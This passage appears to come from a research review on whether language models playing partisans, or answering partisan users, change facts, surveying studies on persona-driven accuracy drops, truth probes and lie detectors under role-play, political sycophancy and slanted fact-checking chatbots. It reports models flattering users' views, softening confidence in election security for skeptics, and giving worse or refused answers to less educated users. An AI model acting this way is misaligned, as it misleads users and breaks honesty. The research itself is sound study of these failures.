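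The match will never be perfect, since models describe groups better than they impersonate them. Reporting and biased weighing can also look the same in a model's output, because a model that has learned that partisans dismiss unwelcome statistics can imitate this without being biased itself. None of the studies below put all three questions to a simulated partisan, so each tests only part of the problem.

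### Worse at chemistry as a Trump supporter

The main evidence that playing a persona impairs a model's performance is old. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) gave four models 19 personas, including a lifelong Democrat, a lifelong Republican, a Barack Obama supporter and a Donald Trump supporter. They then tested the models on 24 tests in subjects such as mathematics, law, medicine and programming, where the persona should make no difference.

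When playing a Trump supporter, GPT-3.5 declined to answer a chemistry question, saying that it supported the president's policies "rather than focusing on scientific knowledge or academic subjects". But refusals like this made up less than 11% of the political personas' errors. On college mathematics, GPT-3.5 scored 39% lower as a Trump supporter than as an Obama supporter, even when Gupta and colleagues counted only the questions it attempted in both roles.

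This apparent impairment may have been the model following instructions. One of the three persona prompts told it that its responses "should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona", and GPT-3.5 may have done so if it associated Trump supporters with poor mathematics. Telling the model not to rely on stereotypes had little or no effect, but adding expertise to the persona, such as changing "a physically disabled person" to "a physically disabled historian" for history questions, considerably narrowed the differences. The researchers tried these remedies on only two pairs of personas, one of which was an atheist and a religious person, but the improvement means the model must still have had much of the knowledge. Asking GPT-3.5 to predict a Trump supporter's answers to the same problems would have been a better check.

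GPT-4 Turbo, a stronger model, did significantly worse on at least one test for 42% of the personas, compared with 80% for the main version of GPT-3.5.

### Do simulated partisans weigh evidence as people do?

In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) used ten models to repeat four experiments that were first run on people and published between 2013 and 2016. In one of the original experiments, participants read about a 2007 energy law. They moved toward their party's position if they expected to have to justify their party affiliation, but not if they expected to have to justify their opinion.

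The models did not show this pattern. Across the experimental conditions, their support for the policies never correlated strongly with people's. The highest correlation was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini on the energy law, and most of the others could have been due to chance. Only three of the ten models answered enough questions to complete all four experiments.

In these main tests, the models had no persona and therefore no party affiliation to justify, so it is not surprising that the instruction failed to make them loyal to a party. Pate and colleagues also gave some of the models demographic personas and again did not find the pattern seen in humans, but they did this only for an experiment on fracking and carbon nanotubes, which tested reactions to politicized science rather than to party endorsements. All four experiments measured policy opinions, and two also measured how strong the arguments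 seemed, but none measured factual beliefs.

Dash and colleagues reported in 2025 that models with assigned personas, including political ones, do show human-like motivated reasoning. Pate and colleagues' finding is compatible with this if the bias comes from the persona and not from cues in the text, which is roughly how they interpret the two results.

### The briefing that made GPT-5.1 more hostile

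America in One Room brought together 526 registered voters in 2019 to read balanced briefings on five policy areas, discuss them in moderated groups and hear from competing experts. The voters took the same survey before and after the event. In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) built a persona for each voter from 13 attributes, including party, and put 72 of the survey questions to GPT-5.1 with and without the briefings. They tested four other models on fewer questions.

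Their main result concerns five statements about "those people", meaning supporters of the opposing party. The table shows how agreement with the statements changed on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Change after the briefing | People | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't know enough | −0.01 | +1.28 | −1.18 |
| They believe things that aren't true | −0.30 | +0.46 | −2.37 |
| They aren't thinking clearly | −1.41 | +0.17 | −3.25 |
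| They have good reasons | +1.01 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| They look out for their own interests | −0.35 | +0.67 | +0.13 |
| Published average | −0.21 | +0.50 | −1.36 |
| Average with "good reasons" reversed | −0.62 | +0.53 | −1.31 |

People became less hostile to the other party, while GPT-5.1's simulated voters became more hostile. Wali and Tayyab call this self-sycophancy. Ordinary sycophancy is deference to the user, whereas here the model, in their account, conforms to its own stereotype of the persona instead of reasoning from the material. This would be a version of the reporting explanation in which the model misreports how partisans react, though Wali and Tayyab acknowledge that answers alone can't establish the mechanism.

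The last row is recalculated because the published averages appear to count agreement that opponents "have good reasons" as hostility, which hides most of the improvement among people. When that statement's scoring is reversed, GPT-5.1's result still holds, but Gemini's shift falls from six and a half times the human shift to about twice.

As a control, Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefings with articles on subjects such as pasta, gardening and chess, and GPT-5.1's simulated voters became 0.75 points less hostile. They take the contrast as evidence that political content triggers the stereotype. But these articles shouldn't change anyone's view of the other party, and they moved the answers further than the policy briefing did. Wali and Tayyab didn't measure how much answers shift when nothing relevant has changed, so we can't easily tell how much of the +0.50 reflects a stereotype.

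GPT-5.1 may also have misinterpreted the question, which didn't say who "those people" were. Simulated independents showed the largest rise in hostility, at 0.69 points, even though independents have no single opposing party. When the statements named the opposing party, the rise among simulated Democrats and Republicans fell from about 0.39 points to 0.24. Gemini's simulated partisans became 0.42 points more critical of their own party, if the scale runs the same way. That looks like the opposite of favoritism toward one's own side, which is how Wali and Tayyab describe it.

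The survey also had nine factual items, which would have been the most useful here, but Wali and Tayyab report no separate result for them. The study therefore can't show whether simulated partisans would accept an unwelcome statistic from a briefing.

### Peers and slogans

Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, gave 12 freely downloadable models the demographics and personality scores of 341 people who had rated true or false statements about immigration or oil and fuel. The models rated each statement from 0 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), were shown the other participants' ratings that the real person had seen, and could then revise their own.

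Eleven of the 12 models moved toward their peers more consistently than people did, and for eight of them the difference was too large to be chance. Someone who reasons toward a preferred conclusion should resist unwelcome opinions, so the models did nearly the opposite of what a stubborn partisan would do. However, the peers came from the whole experiment, not just the persona's own party.

The models' own knowledge may have affected how they played the role in their first ratings, before any peer influence. Two thirds of the statements were false. People's average rating was 2.25, while models that reason before answering averaged 1.45 and the others 2.55. Proma and colleagues suggest that the reasoning models may have been better at spotting the false statements. That would be another case of simulated people knowing too much, but the averages combine true and false statements, and a model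 that disagreed with everything would also score low. The two groups of models also came from different developers, with only Qwen and gpt-oss models in the reasoning group and only Gemma and Llama models in the other.

A partisan role clearly affects which messages a model endorses. Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, asked six small models to answer as a typical, left-leaning or right-leaning social media user and rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to endorse 7,730 tweets about the war in Ukraine. For tweets without persuasion techniques, the left- and right-leaning users' average ratings differed by only 0.08 points. For tweets with slogans, name-calling, loaded language or appeals to fear, the difference was 1.02 points, with right-leaning users more favorable. For excerpts from news articles, the difference was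 0.24 points without such techniques and 0.52 with them.

Antelmi and colleagues compared different messages, not the same message with and without a slogan, so the tweets with loaded language may also have taken different positions on the war. Their results therefore don't show that simulated partisans fall for rhetoric that suits their side. Endorsing a tweet is also different from believing it. A model could predict that a right-leaning user would share a slogan and still rate its factual content as false if asked as itself.

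### Looking for the truth inside the model

Answers alone often can't distinguish reporting from biased weighing, so some researchers examine the model's activations. These are the long lists of numbers that represent each word or part of a word, which the model updates layer by layer. Researchers use statements known to be true or false to train a truth probe, a simple classifier that tells the two apart by their activations. They then apply the probe to new statements, including ones the model processes while playing a partisan.

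Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used probes on Llama 3.3 70B while it played 15 historical personas, ten of them real people such as Charles Darwin. Given only a prompt, the model identified itself as the right person in every test. The probe still placed claims the person would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible ether, close to other falsehoods. The believed claims scored slightly higher than false claims on the same topics that the person would have rejected, but they stayed on the false side.

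Llama's behavior when challenged supports the reading that it is reporting what Darwin would say. Sturgeon and colleagues had the model assert one of these outdated beliefs, then asked whether it was sure and added that many experts disagreed. Even after extra training on in-character answers, it stood by only 14% of the false beliefs, compared with 65% of claims that were accepted in the persona's time and are still considered true. It often withdrew the claim while staying in character.

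But probes can mislead, because truth tends to coincide with other properties in their training data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked three models nearly 1,500 yes-or-no questions, both as an assistant and as one of 15 personas who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They kept only questions that all three models answered correctly as an assistant and wrongly in role. This selection covers two of the three questions in the test above and shows that the models could give the right answers out of character.

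They then placed the correct and the incorrect answer after the same persona prompt, so that a probe couldn't use the prompt as a clue. Many of the eight existing probes failed. Some were tracking how likely an answer was, or whether it followed instructions, and a model told to play a flat-earther follows instructions by giving a false answer. A new probe, whose training data included answers that conflicted with instructions, was the best at separating true from false. Its success suggests that the distinction remains in the activations during role-play, but doesn't show that the model uses it to produce its answer.

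### Partisan roles from the inside

In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) studied models playing partisans. Kozlowski also led the GPT-3 study of partisan views on COVID-19. The prompts were minimal, either "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" or "Respond as an American conservative Republican". Most of the results come from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, but they repeated the work on seven others with up to 70 billion parameters.

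They trained three kinds of truth probe on uncontroversial statements based on Wikipedia articles, with no persona in the prompt. The probes were 94% to 99% accurate on similar held-out statements. Accuracy stayed high when the model played a liberal or a conservative, although one probe's accuracy fell from 97% to 88% for the conservative. A partisan role therefore doesn't seem to erase the model's distinction between true and false in general.

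The researchers then applied the same probes to 360 claims on 12 disputed topics, including climate change, the pandemic and election fraud. For claims that liberals would be expected to endorse, the main probe's median probability of truth was 86% with no persona, 98% when the model played a liberal, and well below 50% when it played a conservative. The probabilities for claims associated with conservatives shifted in the other direction.

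This looks like the opposite of what Sturgeon and colleagues found, and it could mean that a partisan role changes what the model treats as true. The difference could also come from when the readings were taken. Kozlowski and colleagues took theirs just before the model began its answer, when the activations may already reflect what it is about to say, while Sturgeon and colleagues took theirs at the end of the statement. A probe that partly tracks the coming answer will shift with the role even if the model's knowledge stays the same. The failures that von Klinski and colleagues found make this a serious possibility.

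The role changes the model's internal associations as well as its final answer. With no persona, Llama's activations showed almost no relationship between how liberal a word was and how good it was (a correlation of 0.02). When the model played a liberal, words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good" (0.75), and when it played a conservative, words closer to "conservative" were (0.79). The differences between the two roles resembled those between simple word models trained separately on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. A model might need to change its associations this way just to work out what a partisan would say, so the result is compatible with both reporting and biased weighing.

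The disputed claims are also a poor test of knowledge. GPT-5 mini generated the expectations about which side would endorse each claim, and the results don't separate true, false and debatable claims. Llama tends to endorse liberal positions when it has no persona, so its default answers can't be used to sort them. Llama did stick to some facts while playing a partisan. Even as a conservative, it rarely denied that climate change is real, and the probes rated many conservative claims as untrue whichever side it was playing.

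The method that von Klinski and colleagues used on models playing flat-earthers would also suit models playing partisans. It would need checkable claims, such as whether unemployment fell under Obama, that a model gets right as itself and wrong as a Democrat or a Republican. Finding enough of them may be hard if current models get the numbers wrong in role as rarely as GPT-3.5 did.

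## Do assistants tell Democrats and Republicans different facts?

Assistants adjust their political answers to the user, but the changes researchers have found are mostly in which facts an answer includes and how firmly it states them. No study described here asked an assistant for a published statistic, such as the unemployment rate, and compared the numbers it gave to Democrats and Republicans. The closest tests cover climate change, vaccines and election fraud, and in those tests the assistants' basic claims mostly stayed the same.

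In all of these studies the model plays nobody, and only the user differs. The model learns about the user from a user identity cue, which may be a stated party, opinions expressed earlier in the conversation or notes that ChatGPT has kept from past chats. (Operators can also give an assistant a political voice of its own, which is a separate matter.)

### Four degrees of change

If a Democrat and a Republican each ask an assistant what the US unemployment rate was in December 2016, its answers could differ in four ways.

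| What changes | Example | Leakage? |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | One answer is warmer than the other | No |
| Choice and order of facts | Both give the rate, but one adds that it had halved since 2009 and the other that many people had stopped looking for work | No |
| Stated confidence | One presents the rate as settled, and the other says that many people dispute it | Yes |
| The factual claim | One puts the rate just under 5%, and the other puts it at 7% | Yes |

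Only the last two count as leakage in the strict sense, because the correct figure and the strength of the evidence for it don't depend on who is asking. A one-sided choice of facts can also mislead people, but every sentence in the answer would still be true.

This scale doesn't cover opinions. An assistant that supports a carbon tax when talking to a Democrat and opposes one when talking to a Republican is being politically sycophantic, but it hasn't changed any factual claim.

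### When the answer itself changes

The clearest evidence that a description of the user can change a factual answer comes from a study that did not test the effect of political party. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B on 1,817 multiple-choice questions, with a short biography of the user before each question. The biographies varied the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin. About half the questions came from science exams and the rest from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

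All three models got fewer TruthfulQA questions right when the prompt's biography described a less educated user than when the prompt had no biography. The drops were smaller on the science questions, and GPT-4's could be due to chance.

Refusals count against accuracy, so a lower score doesn't always mean more false answers. Claude refused to answer less educated non-native speakers almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user biography. In one refusal, it said the terminology seemed to be outside the user's experience of life in a small village. But GPT-4 almost never refused anyone, so its drop on TruthfulQA must come from wrong answers to questions it got right for other users.

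A user's party could affect answers in the same way. GPT-3.5 did worse at mathematics when Gupta and colleagues had it play a Trump supporter, and an assistant that treats a user's party as a sign of education might give that user worse answers. This is speculation. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested three models from 2023 and 2024, and they acknowledge that their biographies, most of which a language model wrote, may be caricatures that exaggerate the effect.

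Newer assistants seem to stick to at least one well-established fact whatever the user believes. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3. In the climate conversations, the user first revealed through small talk one of five views of the science, ranging from strong skepticism to strong acceptance. The user then asked about climate change and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two language models scored the answers from 0 to 10, where 10 meant that warming is serious and that humans cause it.

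Five of the six systems kept the same position for every user, and Grok moved furthest toward the skeptics. All six adapted to the user's taste on pineapple on pizza, which Timoneda included as a control, so the five had not simply failed to detect the cue.

The climate score combines a factual item (whether humans cause warming) with a judgment about how serious warming is, so Grok may have shifted on only one of them. The users also revealed their views on climate, and Timoneda did not test party labels, so the results don't show what Grok would tell a Republican who had never mentioned climate.

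### How sure the assistant sounds

Assistants seem to change their stated confidence more readily than their claims. In *AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026), a DeepSeek model posed as a user and argued with ChatGPT-4o or Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines. It played five kinds of user, from a progressive activist to a right-wing populist, each in a confrontational, curious or sympathetic tone. Each of the 15 combinations ran 100 times. The simulated users had lists of beliefs to defend and tried to win the chatbot over, but did not name their ideology.

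After the debates, in the same session, the user asked six questions, worded identically in every run. In three, the user asked how confident we can be, on a scale from 0 to 100, that global warming is man-made, that the 2020 elections were secure and that vaccines don't cause autism. The other three were open questions on the same subjects.

Both chatbots expressed different levels of confidence to different users. ChatGPT's confidence in the security of the 2020 elections differed even between the mainstream conservative and the right-wing populist. Grok's average confidence figures for the elections spanned roughly the top fifth of the scale, while its figures for global warming and vaccines stayed closer to 100. Even the most skeptical users therefore got high confidence figures for the accepted view.

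Bisbee and colleagues also counted how often Grok gave exactly 100. The differences look larger on this measure, but it treats a fall from 100 to 99 the same as a fall from 100 to 50.

The open questions are more informative about content.

| Open question | ChatGPT | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Did many illegal immigrants vote in 2020? | Explicit "no" in about 60–70% of answers to the populist and over 85% of answers to centrists and liberals | Explicit "no" in about 65% of answers to the populist and 75% of answers to liberals |
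| What is the main cause of global warming? | No pattern by ideology | Slightly more mentions of natural causes to conservatives |
| Do vaccines do more harm than good? | Explicit "no" to practically everyone | Explicit "no" in over 90% of answers to most users, and 85–90% to the populist in two of the three tones |

The softer answers about illegal voting usually acknowledged "concerns" or "allegations" and then said that investigations had found no evidence. They made the same factual claim, but less bluntly. The difference between a softened answer and an unambiguous denial is small, though. The coding rules count "no evidence" as an unambiguous denial, yet Bisbee and colleagues give "no credible evidence of widespread fraud" as an example of softening.

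They regard their estimates as a ceiling, because the simulated users express their politics more clearly and consistently than most real people do. The debates are another reason for caution, because when the chatbot was later asked about illegal voting, it may have been responding to an argument it had just heard and not to the kind of person who made it. The populist's list of beliefs included the claim that concerns about non-citizen voting get unfair treatment, and the mainstream liberal's included the claim that stories of illegal voting are exaggerated.

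Global warming is a cleaner test of inferred politics because it was not one of the debate topics. ChatGPT's account of the main cause did not depend on the user, but Grok's numerical confidence varied somewhat. Grok also conceded the most on climate in Timoneda's experiment, so two separate studies suggest that it is an exception.

Bisbee and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4o in early 2026, when it was already an old model. Their results are therefore more useful for knowing what kind of change to look for than for estimating how much current assistants hedge.

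### Which facts users get

Most of the remaining evidence is about which facts models present. One benchmark, *Consistency AI* (Banyas, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), tests whether models give every user the same facts. Each prompt opens with "Here's a bit about me", describes the user's age, sex, personality and work, and then asks for five facts about a topic, a source for each and a final verdict. The study covered 19 models, 100 invented users and 15 topics, including inflation, vaccines and US crime statistics. The user descriptions in the full version don't include party, though an early prototype had users such as a New York Democrat and a climate activist.

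To compare two answers, a separate program turns each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

cosine similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Here u and v are the lists, u · v is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |u| is the square root of the sum of u's squared entries. A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means the answers have little in common. With 100 users, there are 4,950 pairs of answers per topic, or 74,250 per model across all topics.

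The average score was 0.866. Among the models, Grok-3 scored highest, at 0.907, and the small Mixtral 8x7B lowest, at 0.790.

| Topic | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Job market | 0.787 |
| Vaccines | 0.851 |
| Climate change | 0.866 |
| US crime statistics | 0.870 |
| Inflation | 0.875 |
| Leaders of the G7 countries | 0.895 |

These scores can't reliably detect a changed fact. "Unemployment was 4.9%" and "Unemployment was 9.4%" are almost the same sentence, so they would probably get a high similarity score even though at most one can be true. Two accurate sentences, one about wages and one about hiring in hospitals, would probably score lower. An assistant that misled every Republican about one number could therefore score higher than one that gave everybody accurate but varied facts. Banyas and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot verify whether the facts are true.

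Repetition across answers raises the score. Claude 3.5 Haiku got the highest score of any model on any topic for its answers about powerful militaries, which all began with the statement that the United States has the most powerful one. Mixtral got the lowest score, 0.55, on crime statistics, but many of those answers were error messages.

The benchmark also does not measure how much two answers to the same user differ, and its measure of leakage depends on that comparison. If two answers to one user also had a similarity of 0.87, the descriptions would have had no effect.

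Banyas and colleagues attribute the low score for the job market to how volatile and complex the subject is. A simpler explanation is that the prompt mentions the user's occupation, so a finance student and a retired truck driver may get facts about different parts of the job market, and both may find that helpful.

The paper comes closest to showing a model change its factual claims between users in a set of examples from Gemma 3 4B, a very small Google model. The model told one user that workers aged 55 to 64 hold the largest share of US jobs, which is false. It told another that older workers' participation in the labor force was rising steadily, and a third that it had fallen sharply during the pandemic and then recovered. Banyas and colleagues treat the last two claims as a contradiction, although both could be true of different periods. Nothing in the examples suggests that the mistakes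 depended on the users' politics.

### Real accounts before the midterms

The most realistic test used people's own ChatGPT accounts. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes an audit of 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races in the last days before the 2026 midterms. A browser extension sent each account the same questions four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the current administration, voting advice and local election news. The researchers knew each participant's party but never told ChatGPT, which could only infer it from past conversations.

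Two language models rated each answer from −3 (favors the Democrats) to +3 (favors the Republicans), without being told whether memory was on. Each setting had two answers, so the researchers could use the difference between the two answers without memory as a baseline and subtract it from the difference between answers with and without memory. ConsistencyAI has no such baseline.

Memory added 0.12 standard deviations to the difference, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Answers with memory on also moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's party, although the statistical evidence for this is weaker. If the shift was the same size for both parties, memory moved the answers for Democrats and Republicans about 0.2 standard deviations apart, which is less than 0.2 points.

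The slant seems to have come from which facts ChatGPT chose to emphasize, since the researchers found no substantial differences in its tone or sources. It recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. However, the judges rated slant, not accuracy, so a factual error in the user's favor would also have raised the score, and the published figures don't separate such errors from selective emphasis.

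The estimate could be too low, because ChatGPT can often see a user's name and approximate location even with memory off. It is also preliminary, and CITP Blog warns that it may change. Still, it suggests that the large effects in scripted debates may be a poor guide to what people see in ordinary use. Bisbee and colleagues found that Grok recommended clearly different news outlets to liberals and conservatives. But their users had argued about politics for the whole session before asking for recommendations, whereas most people's chat histories are probably about recipes, homework and work emails.

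In an older experiment, from 2023, Lazovich told ChatGPT-3.5 the user's political affiliation outright before asking it factual questions about public figures and organizations. According to *Filter bubbles and affective polarization in user-personalized large language model outputs*, left-leaning users tended to get more positive statements about left-leaning politicians. A model can do that without saying anything false, by mentioning a senator's achievements and leaving out the scandals, so the result is also evidence about which facts the model selects.

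### Opinions move much further

The largest reported effects concern the model's opinions. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models three standard political tests and changed only one sentence about the user. When the prompt said nothing about the user, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70–77% of 500 survey questions that strongly divide the parties. When the user wrote "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", that share fell to 14–43%. The same sentence with "progressive Democrat" raised it only to 85–93%.

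On the 30 most partisan questions, presenting the user as an ordinary American, a student or a retiree changed the answers less than a tenth as much as the conservative cue did.

The models may read the conservative cue as an instruction to answer like a conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel respond to this objection partly by asking the models which answer the user wanted to hear. The models picked the Democratic-leaning answer 75% of the time with no cue, 87% with the progressive cue and 19% with the conservative one. This suggests that the models form expectations about the user even when they have been told nothing about them.

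Törnberg and Schimmel's other reply is weaker. The models that began furthest to the left moved furthest to the right, and they say instruction-following would produce the opposite pattern. But if the conservative cue works as an instruction that moves every model to roughly the same conservative position, the models that began furthest to the left will also move furthest. The pattern fits both explanations, and it rests on only six models. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that instruction-following probably plays some part.

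*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of a user's political identity from the effect of the opinion they express. Thirteen models commented on 450 short invented news items, each with some facts favoring each side. In one, stricter air quality standards lead to a 22% rise in renewable energy projects and a 12% rise in manufacturers' compliance costs. Some prompts named the user's political group, such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives", some included a first-person opinion without identifying the user's group, and some did both.

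The models that shifted most in response to opinions were not necessarily the ones that shifted most in response to group labels. When a prompt included both, the shift was usually smaller than the sum of the two separate effects. The difference between opinions and labels limits what we can conclude from Timoneda's climate result and from *AI Pandering*, because users in both studies revealed their politics through opinions. A model whose answers don't shift in response to a skeptic's opinions might still shift in response to the word "Republican".

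Fu and colleagues also had their judges flag answers that left out one side's facts, which would mean the model had changed which facts it reported. Because each news item fixes the figures, the experiment could also show whether a model misreports the 22% to suit the user, but none of the four flags covers that.

Several other studies also found that models adapt their political answers to the user. An MIT study of 16 million responses about the 2024 election found that cues such as "I am a Democrat" could sway models (reported in Fortune, 2025). *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* examined ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions and found that ChatGPT adapted its answers to the politics it inferred. Researchers at Penn State found that models mirrored users' political views more when the models could infer those views accurately from the conversation.

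In *AI Pandering*, the chatbots moved toward the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. One measure behind such figures relies on the model that played the user, which ended a debate with a codeword when it judged that it had won. People who argue with chatbots may also overestimate their own persuasiveness, but a chatbot can keep looking for common ground without changing its position.

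A model that changes its opinions for different users may still tell them the same facts. In Timoneda's experiment, GPT-5.5 mirrored every user's views on abortion but did not change its position on climate change. A large shift in a model's answers to a political test is therefore weak evidence that it tells Democrats and Republicans different facts.

### Good service, or a different question

An assistant that adapts to its reader may be working as intended. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users, "The more you use it, the more useful it becomes" (quoted in CJR, 2026). A factory owner and a retiree who ask how tariffs have affected the country may reasonably want different examples, and no answer can include every relevant fact.

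That argument works better for a user's job than for their party. One of the questions in the Princeton audit was how tariffs had affected the country, and those effects are the same for Democrats and Republicans. ChatGPT's answers also moved slightly toward the user's own side. If it were filling gaps in what people knew, one might expect it to give Democrats more of the Republican case, and Republicans more of the Democratic case.

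Some of the adaptation looks more like stereotyping than service, as in a harmless example from *AI Pandering*. After the political debates, the simulated users asked for restaurant recommendations. The progressive activist, one of five users, received 39% of ChatGPT's health-food suggestions without having asked for vegan food.

Softer wording is easier to defend. A user who believes that many illegal immigrants voted in 2020 may listen more readily to an answer that acknowledges the allegations before rejecting them than to a flat "no". Whether this works depends on what the user believes afterward, which *AI Pandering* could not measure because its users were simulated. The defense doesn't extend to the confidence figures. For those, the chatbot was told to "just provide the number", so it could not soften its wording, and the evidence was the same for every user.

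The cue may also change how the model interprets the question. After a long debate about weaknesses in voting systems, the model could read "How confident can we be that the 2020 elections were secure?" as asking whether anyone could have tampered with the vote, rather than whether anyone did. A lower number might then be a fair answer to the question as the model read it. Questions about whether many illegal immigrants voted or whether vaccines cause autism are harder to reinterpret.

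Even a question about the unemployment rate can have more than one reasonable answer. A broader official measure, which includes people who have given up looking for work and part-time workers who want full-time jobs, was about twice as high as the headline rate in December 2016. An assistant might guess that a Republican asking about the Obama years means this broader measure. If it gives both figures and explains the difference, the Republican simply gets an additional fact. If it calls the higher figure "the unemployment rate" while giving a Democrat the headline rate, it has told the two users different things, and neither is likely to find out.

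Timoneda points out that neither OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, nor Anthropic's 2025 post on political even-handedness covers how an assistant should treat a user whose politics it has inferred. Cen, one of the researchers on the 2024 election study, suggested to Fortune that an assistant could start with a fairly generic answer and let the user shape the conversation. The user would then at least know what they had asked for.

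### A gap between users is not proof of role-play

An assistant that gave Democrats and Republicans different facts would not necessarily be simulating a partisan. During training, people rate a model's answers and tend to prefer those that agree with them, so the model learns to agree. It can agree with a Republican without working out what else a Republican would believe.

The two explanations predict somewhat different mistakes. If the model is simulating Republicans, it should overstate unemployment under Obama even to a Republican user who has said nothing about the economy, and it should make the same errors as when it is told to play a Republican. If it has only learned to agree with users, it should change its answer mainly after the user expresses a view.

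A party label blurs this distinction, because a model can use it to guess what the user would like to hear. The models in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment readily made such guesses when asked. A shift that follows the label alone could therefore come from role-play or from pleasing the user. An assistant's ability to predict partisans' answers could help it please them even without role-play.

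## Can a partisan role or partisan training alter the model's later answers?

There are three ways users can get partisan answers without asking for them. A company can give its chatbot a political voice, a role-play can carry over into later questions in the same conversation, or a developer can train a model on politically slanted material. Training appears to have the broadest effect, even when the examples are accurate and mention no party. But most of the experiments measured political leanings, and none of those described below had the model give a published statistic such as the unemployment rate.

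### A fact-checker with a political voice

Users of the social network X ask its chatbot Grok whether posts are true. Republicans tend to choose Grok over the more neutral Perplexity for this, according to preliminary work that He, Horne and Nevo cite in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026). The three researchers built two fact-checking chatbots on GPT-5.1 and tested them with 705 US adults to see how a political voice affects the facts a chatbot gives.

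One chatbot had a system prompt (a company's standing instructions to the model) with instructions to reflect left-leaning principles, and the other had one with instructions to reflect right-leaning principles. Each could search only news outlets on its own side, such as *The Guardian* and *Mother Jones* for the left-leaning chatbot and Fox News and Breitbart for the right-leaning one. Both had to open with a verdict (true, false or unverifiable) and, where possible, cite a fact-checking site such as Snopes.

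Participants rated their trust in eight recent political headlines, half of them false, on a five-point scale. They then questioned a chatbot about each headline and rated their trust in the headline again. In the first study, 412 people used each of the two chatbots for four headlines. In the second, 293 people chose one chatbot and used it throughout.

| Headlines labeled correctly | Left-leaning chatbot | Right-leaning chatbot |
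|---|---|---|
| False headlines | 90–91% | 85–91% |
| True headlines | 88–91% | 80–86% |

Factual accuracy therefore stayed mostly the same, although the right-leaning chatbot was slightly less accurate in both studies. The voice and the sources changed together, so the experiment can't show which caused the difference. A chatbot that can search only right-leaning outlets may have trouble confirming an Associated Press story, and a verdict of "unverifiable" counts as incorrect.

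The test was also fairly easy. All the false headlines came from fact-checking organizations, and the chatbots had to consult such organizations when they could, so a single search would often find the answer. He and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which ChatGPT, without web search, labeled only 15% of true headlines as true.

These accuracy figures don't separate headlines that favor Democrats from headlines that favor Republicans. So we can't tell from them whether a chatbot's mistakes mostly favored its own side, which would be partisan bias, or favored both sides equally, which would just make it less reliable.

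People accepted corrections from the other side's chatbot. The table shows how their trust changed, depending on the verdict.

| Average change in trust | Used both chatbots | Chose one |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, labeled true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, labeled false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, labeled false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, labeled true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

For false headlines, the perceived political distance between the user and the chatbot made no detectable difference. For true headlines, trust rose only negligibly more when the chatbot shared the user's politics. The effect was larger for true headlines that were unwelcome to the user's side, where a chatbot that seemed very distant politically raised trust less than one that seemed moderately distant.

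No group rated the headlines twice without using a chatbot, so some of the change in trust could come from rating them a second time. That effect was probably small, because trust moved toward the chatbot's verdict even when the verdict was wrong. A true headline lost about as much trust from a wrong verdict as it gained from a right one. The chatbots also gave nearly the same verdict each time they checked a given headline, so a mistake would reach almost everyone who asked about it.

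When people could choose a chatbot, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. If two such chatbots disagreed about a fact, Democrats and Republicans would tend to get different answers, even if neither chatbot adapted to its users.

### After the role-play ends

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to argue as a Republican about Obama's economy, and then asks what the unemployment rate was in December 2016. The role-play is still in the model's input, so the model has to infer whether the new question is part of the role-play.

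Much of the research on persistence addresses the opposite problem, in which a model drops a role it is supposed to keep. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that assigned personas fade toward the model's normal behavior over long dialogues. They fade faster when the user sets tasks than when the conversation revolves around the persona. A plain factual question is more like a task, so it should help bring the model out of the role.

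*ANIMASK* (2026) comes closer to the case where the instruction to play a role is gone. Six models acted out stories as assigned characters. When the prompt included the character's description, they stayed in character throughout, with average scores between 87 and 96 out of 100 for knowledge, relationships and traits. Without the description, the models at first inferred the character from the story world and the scenes already played, then drifted away from it. Earlier scenes can therefore sustain a role for a while. But the story was still going on in these tests, whereas a user who says "thanks, now a real question" signals much more clearly that the acting is over.

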